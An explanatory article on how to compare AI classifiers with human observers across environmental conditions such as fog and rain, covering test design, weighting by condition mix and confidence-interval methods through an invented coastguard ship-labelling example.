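# Comparing AI classifiers and human decision-makers across environmental conditions to decide when to rely on each

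## What does it mean to compare an AI and people condition by condition?

A condition-by-condition comparison measures how often an AI and a group of people label the same cases correctly, separately for each environmental condition, such as clear weather, dusk, rain or fog. Researchers and regulators run such comparisons because these conditions change the quality of an image or recording, which may affect the AI's accuracy and people's accuracy by different amounts. A port authority or hospital choosing between the AI and people can then consider when to rely on each, as well as which is better overall.

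The AI in these comparisons is a classifier, a program that assigns each input, such as an image or a sound, to one of a fixed set of classes. An environmental condition is a state of the surroundings that changes the quality of the input, such as fog, background noise or bright sunshine. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) studied a mobile app that marks walkable paths for people with low vision. Three of the twelve participants noticed that the app recognised paths less well in the rain, when wet ground changed colour and puddles changed its appearance. Four noticed errors in bright sunshine, because trees cast patches of light and shadow on the pavement.

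Conditions also vary in intensity. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026) added simulated rain, snow, darkness and sensor noise to test images of birds, each at several intensities. The classifiers' accuracy fell steadily as the snow or noise got heavier.

Per-condition accuracy is the percentage of cases in one condition that a person or a classifier labels correctly. The difficulties come from how people use this percentage.

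### An invented example

Suppose a coastguard wants to know which ships deserve a closer look. One classifier and 20 trained observers label the same 400 ship images, 100 per condition, as "of interest" or not. The coastguard already knows the right answer for every image. This example and all its scores are invented.

| Condition (100 images each) | AI | Observers (average of 20) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
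| Clear weather | 95% | 90% | +5 points |
| Dusk | 88% | 80% | +8 points |
| Rain | 84% | 83% | +1 point |
| Fog | 62% | 74% | −12 points |
| All 400 images | 82.25% | 81.75% | +0.5 points |

The bottom row looks like a draw because the AI is clearly ahead at dusk and far behind in fog, and the two gaps mostly cancel.

The overall accuracy in the bottom row also depends on how many images the testers chose to include from each condition. It is a weighted average, calculated by multiplying the accuracy in each condition by that condition's share of the cases and adding the results. The largest groups therefore affect it most. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes the same point about AI-generated survey samples. The share of real cases that falls in each condition is called the condition mix. The test took a quarter of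 its images from each condition, but few coasts get all four conditions equally often.

On a sunny coast with 70% clear weather and 10% of each other condition, the same per-condition scores average to 89.9% for the AI and 86.7% for the observers. On a coast with 40% fog and 20% of each other condition, the AI averages 78.2% and the observers 80.2%. The ranking flips only because the mix of weather is different. If the other three conditions share the remaining time equally, the observers overtake the AI when there is fog more than 28% of the time.

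The same arithmetic applies to a well-known real case that Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. A program classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They point out that testing it only on light-skinned faces would sharply increase its accuracy without changing its ability.

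In the ship example, the observers become more accurate than the AI somewhere between rain and fog. A change like this in which of the two is more accurate as the condition changes is called a crossover. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) reports a real one. It tested people and three image classifiers of the time on pictures of everyday objects, which the people saw for a fifth of a second each. Without added noise, the classifier VGG-16 scored 89.91% and the people 80.50%. With a little random noise added, VGG-16 dropped to 44.02% and the people only to 75.13%. Those classifiers are long obsolete, so the results don't show what AI can do now, but they do show how far apart two similar-looking scores can move when the input gets slightly worse.

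### What a confidence interval means

All of these percentages come from samples. The 100 fog images represent all the ships the coastguard will see in fog, and a different 100 would have given the AI a somewhat different score. A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the AI's 84 correct answers out of 100 in rain, a standard method gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 90%. The observers' 83% is well within that range, so the AI's one-point lead seems to be weak evidence that it is more accurate in rain.

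*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often such intervals would contain the true value across very many studies. A particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't, so the 95% describes the method rather than that interval. The 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation do, including that nobody picked which results to report after seeing them.

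Even trained researchers misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers were given six false statements about a confidence interval. One was the natural misreading that the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside that interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference.

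The comparison also depends on which true value the tester wants to estimate. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider population of similar items. The coastguard needs generalized accuracy because it will be classifying images other than the 400 in the test. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which images were included in the test. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on the test items without showing a clear difference on the wider population.

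### Replacing people, routing cases or giving advice

The coastguard could act on its table in three ways. It could replace the observers with the AI. It could keep both and route cases, sending each one to a person or the AI by a rule such as "people decide in fog". Or it could leave every decision to the observers and show them the AI's label as advice.

Every number in the table is a standalone accuracy, meaning the accuracy of the person or the AI working without the other. In *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), the FDA, the US medical regulator, recommends that makers of software for marking possible abnormalities on scans report how it performs by itself, with no clinician involved. It also asks for enough cases from each important subset to give that subset its own estimate and confidence interval.

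Replacement and routing both use standalone accuracy directly. For replacement, the coastguard needs one overall figure for the AI and one for the observers, both weighted by the mix of conditions on its own coast. For routing, it needs separate figures for each condition. If an average observer labels the fog images and the AI labels the rest, the expected score on the test mix is 85.25%, three points above the AI alone. Routing can also be based on the program's own output instead of the weather. For example, the same FDA guidance mentions (and leaves outside its scope) programs that pick out patients with normal MRI scans so that no clinician has to review them.

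The highest accuracy any routing rule can reach is the oracle accuracy, the share of cases that at least one of the two gets right. The table doesn't give this figure, and it can't be worked out from per-condition averages. If an observer labels 74% of the fog images correctly and an AI labels 62% correctly, the oracle accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 100%. It is 74% if the AI is right only on images the observer also gets right, and 100% if the AI is right on every image the observer gets wrong. As a real example of errors falling on different cases, Burnell and colleagues describe an AI that beat six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed various cancers that all six had found.

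When an AI only gives advice, the relevant measure is assisted accuracy, the accuracy of a person who decides after seeing the AI's output. The invented test didn't measure this, because nobody in it saw any output. An observer who scores 74% alone in fog might do better with advice from an AI that scores 62%, if the AI catches what she misses and she can tell when to follow it. She might also do worse. The goal is complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They achieve this through appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

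Standalone scores don't show whether that will happen. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, use a mathematical model to show that the result also depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and how much weight the person gives it. The pair, the person alone or the AI alone can be the most accurate, depending on these factors. Regulators also treat the AI's advice as something to test separately. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers studies in which clinicians read scans with the software's help, and the makers of some devices must show that this help improves the clinicians' performance. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a study with intelligence analysts in mind, advises managers to work on both the AI's own error rates and the joint performance of the human-AI team.

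### The tempting conclusion

In the ship table, the AI leads in clear weather, at dusk and in rain but trails badly in fog, so using the AI except in fog raises the expected score. That may well be the right rule, but it doesn't follow from the table alone, because at least five other things have to be true.

1. The test was fair. The AI and the observers must have done the same task on comparable terms. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, ask testers to match the trials and to design around the differences between people and programs, for instance that people tire and programs don't. The images also have to be comparable across conditions. If most of the fog images came from one crowded harbour, the fog row partly measures the harbour. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of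 disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, warn of this sort of confounding when testers break results down by subgroup, even though they consider the breakdown critical.

2. The differences are real. A 12-point gap and a 1-point gap do not deserve the same confidence, yet the rule treats rain just like dusk. With another 100 rain images the observers might easily come out ahead.

3. The coastguard knows what errors cost. Accuracy counts a missed smuggler and a wasted patrol as one error each. Suppose the AI's 5 errors in clear weather are all missed smugglers, while the observers' errors are nearly all false alarms. Then the observers could be the better choice at 90% against 95%.

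4. Somebody can recognise the condition in time. The testers sorted the images into four tidy groups beforehand. On a real evening with drizzle and thickening mist, a person or an instrument has to decide whether this is fog before anyone knows who should label the ship, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

5. The test resembles real use. In the bird study, "snow" consisted of white spots at random positions on the image, which leaves out much of what a snowstorm does to a camera. The people need the same scrutiny. The FDA notes how difficult it is to duplicate a clinic in a laboratory, and an observer six hours into a night watch may not score the 74% that she scored, rested and paying attention, in the test.

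## How should the test be designed so that the comparison is fair?

The coastguard first has to decide whether to photograph ships in real fog or to take clear photographs and add fog with software.

Real photographs capture everything that fog does to a camera image, but those taken in foggy and clear weather may differ in other ways too. For example, yachts may stay in port on foggy days. Photographing one channel with a fixed camera for several months reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

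Adding fog with software lets the tester show the same ship in clear weather and in fog, so any difference in accuracy comes from the fog. The tester also controls exactly how much fog there is. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety*, the bird study, simulated all its bad weather with software. For rain, the researchers drew thin, slanted, light grey lines over photographs of flying birds, then blurred the lines slightly and blended them into the picture. They drew more lines for heavier rain. For snow, they added blurred white spots of different sizes, and made the spots more numerous and more opaque as the snow got heavier. For darkness, they multiplied the brightness of every pixel by a number below one.

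A test that uses simulated conditions covers only the effects that the simulation includes. Real rain also leaves puddles and puts droplets on the lens. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, included both when they tested stop-sign detectors in a driving simulator. Photographs taken at dusk are grainier as well as darker. Fog is even harder to imitate because it hides distant things more than near ones. If each kilometre of mist halves the contrast between a ship and the sky behind it, a ship one kilometre away keeps 50% of its contrast and a ship four kilometres away keeps about 6%. A uniform grey layer over the photograph would fade both ships equally.

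Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, measured how much such omissions matter. They tested programs that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and compared their scores on artificial conditions with their scores on photographs of real ones. For snow the correlation was 0.87, so a program that scored well on artificial snow usually scored well on real snow. The correlation was 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for darkness. Scores on artificial frost predicted scores on real fog better (0.68) than scores on artificial fog did.

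They conclude that artificial degradation is a reliable stand-in on average, which seems fair for ranking programs overall. But an average doesn't help much when the comparison needs a separate answer for fog. Their study also had no human participants. The artificial snow looked different from real snow to a human eye, so even if it is a good substitute for testing programs, it may affect people differently than real snow does.

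Testers can narrow the gap by adjusting the artificial weather until it resembles real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for programs that count people in crowds, measured two visual properties of real rain photographs and two of real snow photographs. It then required every level of artificial weather to fall within the middle 80% of the real values. The paper warns that this checks only those properties and doesn't show that the programs would rank the same way in real weather. The coastguard could sensibly use artificial fog for fine control, plus a smaller set of real fog images to check that the AI and the observers still rank in the same order.

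### Levels and combinations

Testing at one fog level is rarely enough. If the fog is so thin that everybody scores 98%, or so thick that everybody guesses, the test can't separate the AI from the observers. The levels should range from those that allow nearly perfect scores to those that reduce scores to about chance (50% in a task with two possible answers). Most should fall in between, where a crossover is likely to appear. Agnihotri and colleagues used only the middle one of five levels, because earlier work had found the weakest too weak and the strongest too strong. A single level is enough to rank programs but not to locate a crossover. In the bird study, the classifier for large birds stayed above 96% even at 30% brightness, the darkest setting, so the test didn't include levels dark enough to lower its accuracy much.

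Cowley and colleagues warn that people may stop trying when trials are too difficult or frustrating, which is a risk with very hard images. In their experiment, they made 45% of the trials easy and 45% hard, and used the remaining 10% to check that participants were paying attention.

The next choice is whether to vary one condition at a time. Suppose the coastguard runs a second test (the scores are again invented) to see how mist and distance affect accuracy. It starts from clear weather at 1 km, then changes only the weather, then only the distance.

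| Condition | AI | Observers | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 1 km | 96% | 91% | +5 points |
| Mist, 1 km | 91% | 87% | +4 points |
| Clear, 4 km | 92% | 86% | +6 points |
| Mist, 4 km, predicted by adding the two losses | 87% | 82% | +5 points |
| Mist, 4 km, measured | 61% | 75% | −14 points |

The AI loses 5 points in mist and 4 points when ships are distant, so a tester who stops after three conditions would expect it to lose 9 points when both occur, but it loses 35. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here the interaction reverses the ranking of AI and human, and only a test that includes distant ships in mist can reveal it.

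The test should use a factorial design, which combines every level of each factor with every level of the others. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, recommended this to the US Air Force, whose testers were varying one factor at a time when they evaluated programs that recognise military targets. He also urged them to record uncontrolled factors, such as the angle of view, so that the analysis could account for them.

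Vassilev and colleagues used a factorial design with 972 scenarios. They tested every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, and four settings for how well the stop sign was hidden. One detector's output varied most when the thickest fog coincided with night.

Testing factors in combination can also show that one of them causes most of the drop in performance. A car at 30 mph needed about 26 metres to stop. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, the five detectors' average confidence didn't reach the required level until the car was about 13.5 metres away. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness reduced that distance only slightly, to 11 or 12 metres.

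No people took part in those 972 scenarios, and testing people on all of them would have been impractical. Even a test with only four kinds of weather, three distances, and day or night has 24 combinations. At 100 images per combination and ten seconds per image, each observer would need almost seven hours.

To limit the growing number of combinations, Higdon proposes a fractional design, which tests a carefully chosen subset. With three factors at two levels each, four of the eight combinations are enough to estimate each factor's effect if the factors don't interact. If they do, the estimate for each factor also includes the joint effect of the other two, and analysts can't separate the two from these data. A coastguard that suspects mist and distance interact should test every combination of those two and fewer combinations of the other factors. It can also divide the images among the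 observers.

### Matching the two sides

Cowley and colleagues recommend designing around the differences between people and programs, matching the trials, and following good practice from psychology. Good practice includes running a pilot study, recruiting enough participants, randomizing the order of trials and reporting how much people differ. Where people and programs can't be given exactly the same trials, the trials should at least share their main features and difficulty.

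In their worked case, they wanted to know how well people and a classifier recognise a new kind of object after seeing it once. People have a lifetime of experience with cups and dogs, so the researchers used meaningless computer-generated shapes and labelled the classes with letters. Because people can't store an image perfectly, as a program can, participants also got blurred reminders of the classes. The researchers admit that some people may have just matched the test images to the reminders. On hard trials with the new class, the 134 online participants averaged 70.4% and the classifier 36.7%. With classes that both had seen five times, the classifier averaged 79.6% and the participants 71.9%.

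Even when both sides are given the same image, many classifiers work on a shrunken copy of it. If the observers see the full photograph, part of any difference in performance comes from the resizing. The size of the copy matters more for some subjects than others. In the bird study, 90% accuracy required only 180 by 180 pixels for large birds but 384 by 384 for small ones. The observers' screens matter too, especially in online studies, where the tester can't check them.

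The classifier and the people should also have the same answer options. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied voice commands that engineers had distorted so that a speech-recognition program still understood them but people apparently didn't. In an earlier study, nobody could write down the words. But when Lepori and Firestone played a distorted command and the same clip backwards, listeners could tell which one was speech. They could also solve simple sums distorted in the same way. So a test that lets a classifier choose between two labels but asks people to describe what they perceive will underestimate people's ability.

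Viewing time is harder to match. A person who sees a picture for a fifth of a second can't look twice, and a program that processes one still image has no real equivalent of looking longer. The tester has to choose a duration, justify it and report it with the scores.

The AI and the human observers should also get the same instructions, worked examples and access to tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for comparisons of AI with people. The observers also need some practice before the test, so that unfamiliarity with the response buttons doesn't affect their early answers.

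The order of the images can affect people's scores but not a classifier's. If the fog images always come last, fatigue lowers the fog score. If an observer sees a ship in clear weather and then the same photograph with artificial fog, she may remember the ship. The usual solution is to show each observer each ship in only one condition, and to rotate the conditions across observers so that every ship is seen in every condition.

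### Equal conditions or realistic ones?

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, show how an unequal procedure can produce a difference. Their checklist asks researchers to:

- isolate the property they want to study
- align the conditions for both sides
- separate what is necessary for a task from what is merely sufficient
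- test whether a finding holds in other settings
- resist interpreting everything from a human point of view

One of their case studies concerns the second point. Earlier researchers had cropped and blurred photographs until people could only just recognise the object. When they cropped or blurred the image slightly more, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average. For programs tested on the same pairs of images, the drop was only 0.14, and the researchers concluded that human vision relies on features that the programs lacked.

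But people's responses had determined where each image was cropped. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a neural network's responses, to find the smallest crops the network could recognise. Its recognition then dropped by 0.99. The network had a sharp drop too, but at different places in the images. Using the same procedure for people and the network meant giving them different images.

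Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows or is able to do (competence) from what it actually does in a given test (performance). Chimpanzees can't speak English, but this may only reflect the limits of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee. It still didn't learn grammar, which is much better evidence of a real difference from people.

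Firestone recommends three ways to make the comparison fairer. One is to give the program human limits, for example by blurring its input with a simulated eye. Another is to give people the program's limits, for example by having them choose from a fixed list of labels. Where neither works, he suggests adapting the task to each side, as Funke and colleagues did with their crops.

There is a strong objection to applying this to the coastguard. Firestone wants to compare minds, and fatigue or a poor screen gets in the way of that. A coastguard deciding whom to rely on cares about performance. If an observer misses a smuggler because she is tired, the miss still matters, even if she had the competence to spot him. If she does better on duty than in the test because she has binoculars, a radar and ten minutes to watch the ship, that should count too. Equalising the conditions would remove advantages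 and handicaps that will affect the result at sea.

I think the objection is right, but the equal test is still useful because it answers a different question. To find out whether a classifier recognises ships the way people do, or why it fails in fog, the tester should equalise everything except the factor under study. To decide whether people or the classifier should label ships next winter, the tester should give each side the equipment, time and information it will actually have. Cowley and colleagues allow for both designs, since they suggest removing unnecessary fatigue in general but not when the question is whether a program can do better than people at a tiring job. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues also consider tests in the actual workflow essential before a system goes into use.

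Even in a realistic test, both sides should face the same ships at the same moments, and the tester should score them against the same correct answers. The result of a realistic test is harder to explain than that of a controlled one. For example, if the AI loses because its camera sits too low on the cliff, the right response may be to move the camera. A coastguard that can afford both tests should use the realistic one to make the decision and the controlled one to work out what to fix.

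### Who the people are

Human accuracy depends heavily on which humans take the test. Students, retired captains and the coastguard's own observers might get different scores on the same fog images. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because they want to measure AI against the general population. The coastguard instead needs a sample of the observers who would otherwise do the job, including the less experienced ones who work nights.

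The test should also have people work the way they do on the job. If two observers on watch always confer about doubtful ships, the average score of 20 people working alone is the wrong benchmark.

Cowley and colleagues add that members of the research team shouldn't take part, since they have their own ideas about how to do the task. They criticise a well-known claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images, because the program was compared with only one person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report how many people took part and any important differences between the people's test and the AI's. Reporting both would suit a test with ships.

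In online studies it makes sense to drop people who click at random, and Cowley and colleagues recommend screening for them. In a test of working observers, however, lapses of attention are part of what the coastguard needs to measure, so it is safer to report the score both with and without excluding inattentive participants. Lepori and Firestone did a version of this. On average, 77% of their participants passed the checks, and the findings held when they included the others.

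### What the AI trained on

People have seen rain all their lives, but the classifiers in the bird study hadn't trained on the kind of rain used in the test, because the researchers added it only to the test images. The resulting fall in accuracy shows how those classifiers cope with unfamiliar rain, not how well a classifier could do after training in rain. Firestone mentions the same pattern in networks that train on clean images and do far worse than people when tested on noisy ones.

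The version to test also depends on the purpose. A coastguard buying a finished product should test it as sold. One that plans to retrain the AI on local weather should test the retrained version, on ships and days that were not in the training images. Consecutive photographs from one foggy evening are nearly identical, so if some go into training and others into the test, the fog score will be too high. A classifier trained on artificial rain may also learn to ignore the drawn grey lines without getting any better in real rain, and only a test on real photographs can rule that out.

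Success under familiar conditions can also be a poor guide to performance under unfamiliar ones. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95% on new images of the same kind, against 88.39% for people. When they changed the colour of the lines, the network's score fell almost to chance, while people scored 90.52% with white lines instead of black. A test with only black lines would have shown the network clearly ahead of people.

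### Where the correct answers come from

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer for each image. This is easy with artificial fog, since the foggy copy has the same answer as the clear original. It is easier still in a simulator, because the tester chose what to put in the scene. Real fog is harder. If experts supply the answers by looking at the same foggy photographs, they will get some of them wrong.

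Suppose the labelers mislabel 10% of the fog images, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's and the observers'. With two possible answers, a true accuracy of *a* and a share *e* of wrong labels give a measured accuracy of *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. The second term covers wrong answers that count as correct because the label is also wrong. The AI's accuracy in fog falls from 62% to 59.6% and the observers' from 74% to 69.2%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 9.6.

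Related mistakes are worse, because they can favour one side. Experts and observers may well misread the same blurred shapes in the same way. In the extreme case, an observer who shares all the experts' mistakes and makes no others scores 100%, while a perfect classifier scores 90%. An AI trained on the same experts' labels could get a similar unearned advantage.

Ideally, the correct answers should come from better evidence than the test images, such as boarding reports or close-range photographs. If the coastguard has to use experts instead, several should label each ship independently, without seeing the AI's output, and none should be participants in the test.

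Experts will still disagree about some images. These are probably among the hardest, so dropping them makes the test easier than the job. Merging classes can also make the test easier. The bird study combined barn swallows with cliff swallows, and eastern with western meadowlarks, because they look so alike. That is reasonable if an airport doesn't need to tell them apart, but the study's accuracy figures then leave out some of the hardest distinctions a birdwatcher has to make.

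## How are the average and its confidence interval worked out for each condition?

Once every image has a correct label, the AI's 62% in fog is easy to calculate. Calculating its confidence interval takes more care, and the method differs for the AI and the observers because the test includes one AI but 20 people.

### One classifier, 100 images

The AI in the ship test is a fixed classifier, which gives the same label every time it gets the same image. Chance therefore enters its score only through the choice of images. The usual textbook interval for a score like this is

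p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far a sample's score typically falls from the true accuracy.

A better choice is the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In fog, p̂ is 0.62 and n is 100. The interval is centred at 61.6% with a margin of 9.3 points, so it runs from 52.2% to 70.9%.

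| Condition | AI's score | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% | 90.7–99.3% | 88.8–97.8% |
| Dusk | 88% | 81.6–94.4% | 80.2–93.0% |
| Rain | 84% | 76.8–91.2% | 75.6–89.9% |
| Fog | 62% | 52.5–71.5% | 52.2–70.9% |

Wilson's formula calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy, while the textbook formula calculates it from the observed accuracy. Suppose the AI scores 95% on 100 images in clear weather. If its true accuracy were 89%, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the score would be within 1.96 standard errors of 89%, so Wilson's interval includes 89%. The textbook formula uses the observed 95%, which gives a standard error of only 2.2 points, so its interval wrongly excludes 89%.

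The problem gets worse near 100%. If the AI labels 98 of 100 images correctly, the textbook interval extends to 100.7%. If it labels all 100 correctly, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the AI could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval for a perfect score runs from 96.3% to 100%.

Even away from the extremes, the textbook interval is unreliable in ways that are hard to predict. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true value. With 100 cases and a true error rate of 10.6%, a supposed 95% interval contains the true rate 95.2% of the time, but with an error rate of 10.7%, that falls to 91.1%. This happens because the number of errors has to be a whole number, so a tiny change in the true rate can move it into or out of the interval calculated from one possible count.

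Recent work on testing language models supports the same advice. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the textbook formula for large samples.) With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval performed well even in much smaller tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores, after simulating tests with 15 to 100 items.

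Brown and colleagues show that the Wilson interval's coverage dips when the true accuracy is extremely close to 0% or 100%. In a test of 100 images, it can fall to about 84% when the true accuracy is around 99.8%. For more than 40 cases, they prefer a simpler method with similar results, adding two right and two wrong answers to the count and then using the textbook formula. For the AI in clear weather, this gives 88.5% to 98.1%.

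With only 100 images, the confidence interval is fairly wide whichever of these formulas is used. The coastguard would need about 360 fog images to reduce the fog margin from 9 points to 5.

### When the images aren't independent

All the intervals above assume that each image is an independent sample of the ships the coastguard will see. If the 100 fog images come from 10 foggy evenings, that assumption is probably false, since images from the same evening have the same fog, light and traffic.

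Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this can matter, using school maths problems made from templates that each produce many variants of one problem. When a test had 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small language model's score varied from test to test with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

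The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per evening and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in results that comes from differences between evenings. With 10 images per evening and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 100 fog images then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the AI's margin of error in fog grows from 9 points to about 16.

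The value of ρ has to be estimated from data, because a guess could be badly wrong. It was 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Qiu estimated ρ from separate pilot data and widened the intervals accordingly, which raised their coverage on the maths problems to between 93% and 98%.

Estimating the variation between sources from the test itself works less well when there are few sources. Qiu resampled whole software projects from the test data to see how much the score varied. When all 40 tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained the true score. If every fog image comes from one evening, no formula can estimate how much foggy evenings differ from one another. The coastguard should photograph ships on more evenings, even if it takes fewer photographs on each.

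A fixed classifier can also give different labels to two photographs of the same ship taken a minute apart. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes a medical test for this kind of variation, in which testers image the same patient again with the same or different equipment and see whether the AI's output changes.

### Averaging the observers

The coastguard should work out each observer's accuracy in fog, then average the 20 scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of their average is 8/√20, or about 1.8 points.

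The coastguard estimated the standard deviation from only 20 people, so it should replace 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. For 20 people the multiplier is 2.09, which makes the interval in fog the mean ± 3.7 points, or 70.3% to 77.7%.

Pooling everyone's answers would make the margin too small. Twenty people labelled 100 fog images each, and 1,480 of their 2,000 answers were right. Treating these answers as independent trials gives a margin of 1.9 points, about half the size of the margin found without pooling.

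But the answers aren't independent. An observer with poor eyesight will make mistakes on many images, and many observers will make mistakes on a barely visible ship. In the extreme case where all 20 observers gave identical answers, the last 19 would add no information, yet pooling would still count 2,000 trials.

This mistake occurs in published comparisons of AI and people. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* studied AI software that reads X-rays of cats and dogs. Eleven radiologists read many of the same 50 cases, producing over 16,000 separate findings. The researchers then used a test that treats every finding as independent, so a commentary on the study concludes that they probably overstated the statistical significance of their results.

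### Chance in people and chance in images

The interval of ± 3.7 points estimates how much the average might change if a different 20 observers looked at the same 100 images. It leaves out most of the effect of choosing different images. A coastguard that wants to know how its observers will do next winter has to allow for both.

If every observer labels every image, the variance of the human average is approximately

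σ²(people)/P + σ²(images)/I + σ²(residual)/(P·I)

where P is the number of people and I the number of images. The people term reflects how much observers differ in skill. The images term reflects how much images differ in difficulty, meaning the share of observers who would label each one correctly. The residual covers everything else, such as a momentary lapse, or one observer's familiarity with a type of ship that confuses the others. *Significance Testing using the DBM Method*, a guide to a related method from radiology, gives separate variances to the way particular readers respond to particular cases and to leftover error. To separate them, the coastguard would need observers to label some images twice.

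Suppose difficulty in fog has a standard deviation of 30 points, so that some ships are obvious to nearly everyone and others fool most observers. The images term is 30²/100 = 9. The other two terms together come to 8²/20 = 3.2, because the 8-point spread in observers' scores already includes both skill and residual luck. The total is 12.2 and its square root is 3.5, which gives a margin of about ± 7 points, nearly twice the margin from counting only the variation between observers.

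Adding observers can't remove the uncertainty due to images. With unlimited observers, the margin would still be 5.9 points. Adding images helps much more, as these designs for the fog test show. Their margins use the multiplier 1.96, which makes them slightly too small with only 20 observers.

| Design | Total answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 observers, all label the same 100 images | 2,000 | ± 6.8 points |
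| 200 observers, all label the same 100 images | 20,000 | ± 6.0 points |
| 20 observers, all label the same 400 images | 8,000 | ± 4.4 points |
| 20 observers, 400 images, each observer labels 100 | 2,000 | ± 4.6 points |

The last design needs no more work from the observers than the original test. Each image gets labels from five people instead of 20, which loses little information because people's labels for the same ship mostly agree. The extra work is collecting 300 more fog images and finding their correct labels.

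Researchers can easily miss this when they plan a study. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* points out that conventional planning methods don't treat the images or other stimuli as a source of random variation, so a researcher using them would conclude that recruiting more people is always enough.

The AI's Wilson interval already accounts for chance variation in which images were sampled, as long as the images are independent. In fog, the AI's margin is 9 points, which is wider than the observers' because the AI gives only one answer per image, while the observers' score on each image is an average over 20 people.

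The calculation should leave out the people term if the 20 observers are the coastguard's entire staff and will remain so, because there is no larger group of people to generalise to. For the original design, this leaves a margin of about 6 points.

### Estimating both from real answers

In practice the coastguard doesn't know the standard deviation of image difficulty, so it has to estimate it from the table of 2,000 right and wrong answers. Analysts can do this in several ways.

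One is mixed-effects logistic regression. It models the probability that a given observer labels a given image correctly:

log(probability right / probability wrong) = b + (observer's skill) + (image's easiness)

Software estimates b and how widely skill and easiness vary. This works even when each observer sees only some of the images, as in the split design above. The analyst can also add terms for distance or time of day.

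Converting b back to a percentage, however, gives the accuracy of a typical observer on a typical image, which is easy to mistake for the average accuracy. If difficulty varies as widely as in the fog example, the typical figure could be about 85% when the average is 74%, because the very hard images lower the average but hardly affect the typical figure. To get the average, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over the full range of observers and images. These models are also hard to fit to small samples, as Arawjo notes.

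Another method, the bootstrap, imitates repeating the test. A computer randomly draws 20 observers from the original 20 and 100 images from the original 100, allowing repeats in both draws. It then averages those observers' answers to those images. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Redrawing only the observers would leave out the variation that comes from which images happened to be chosen.

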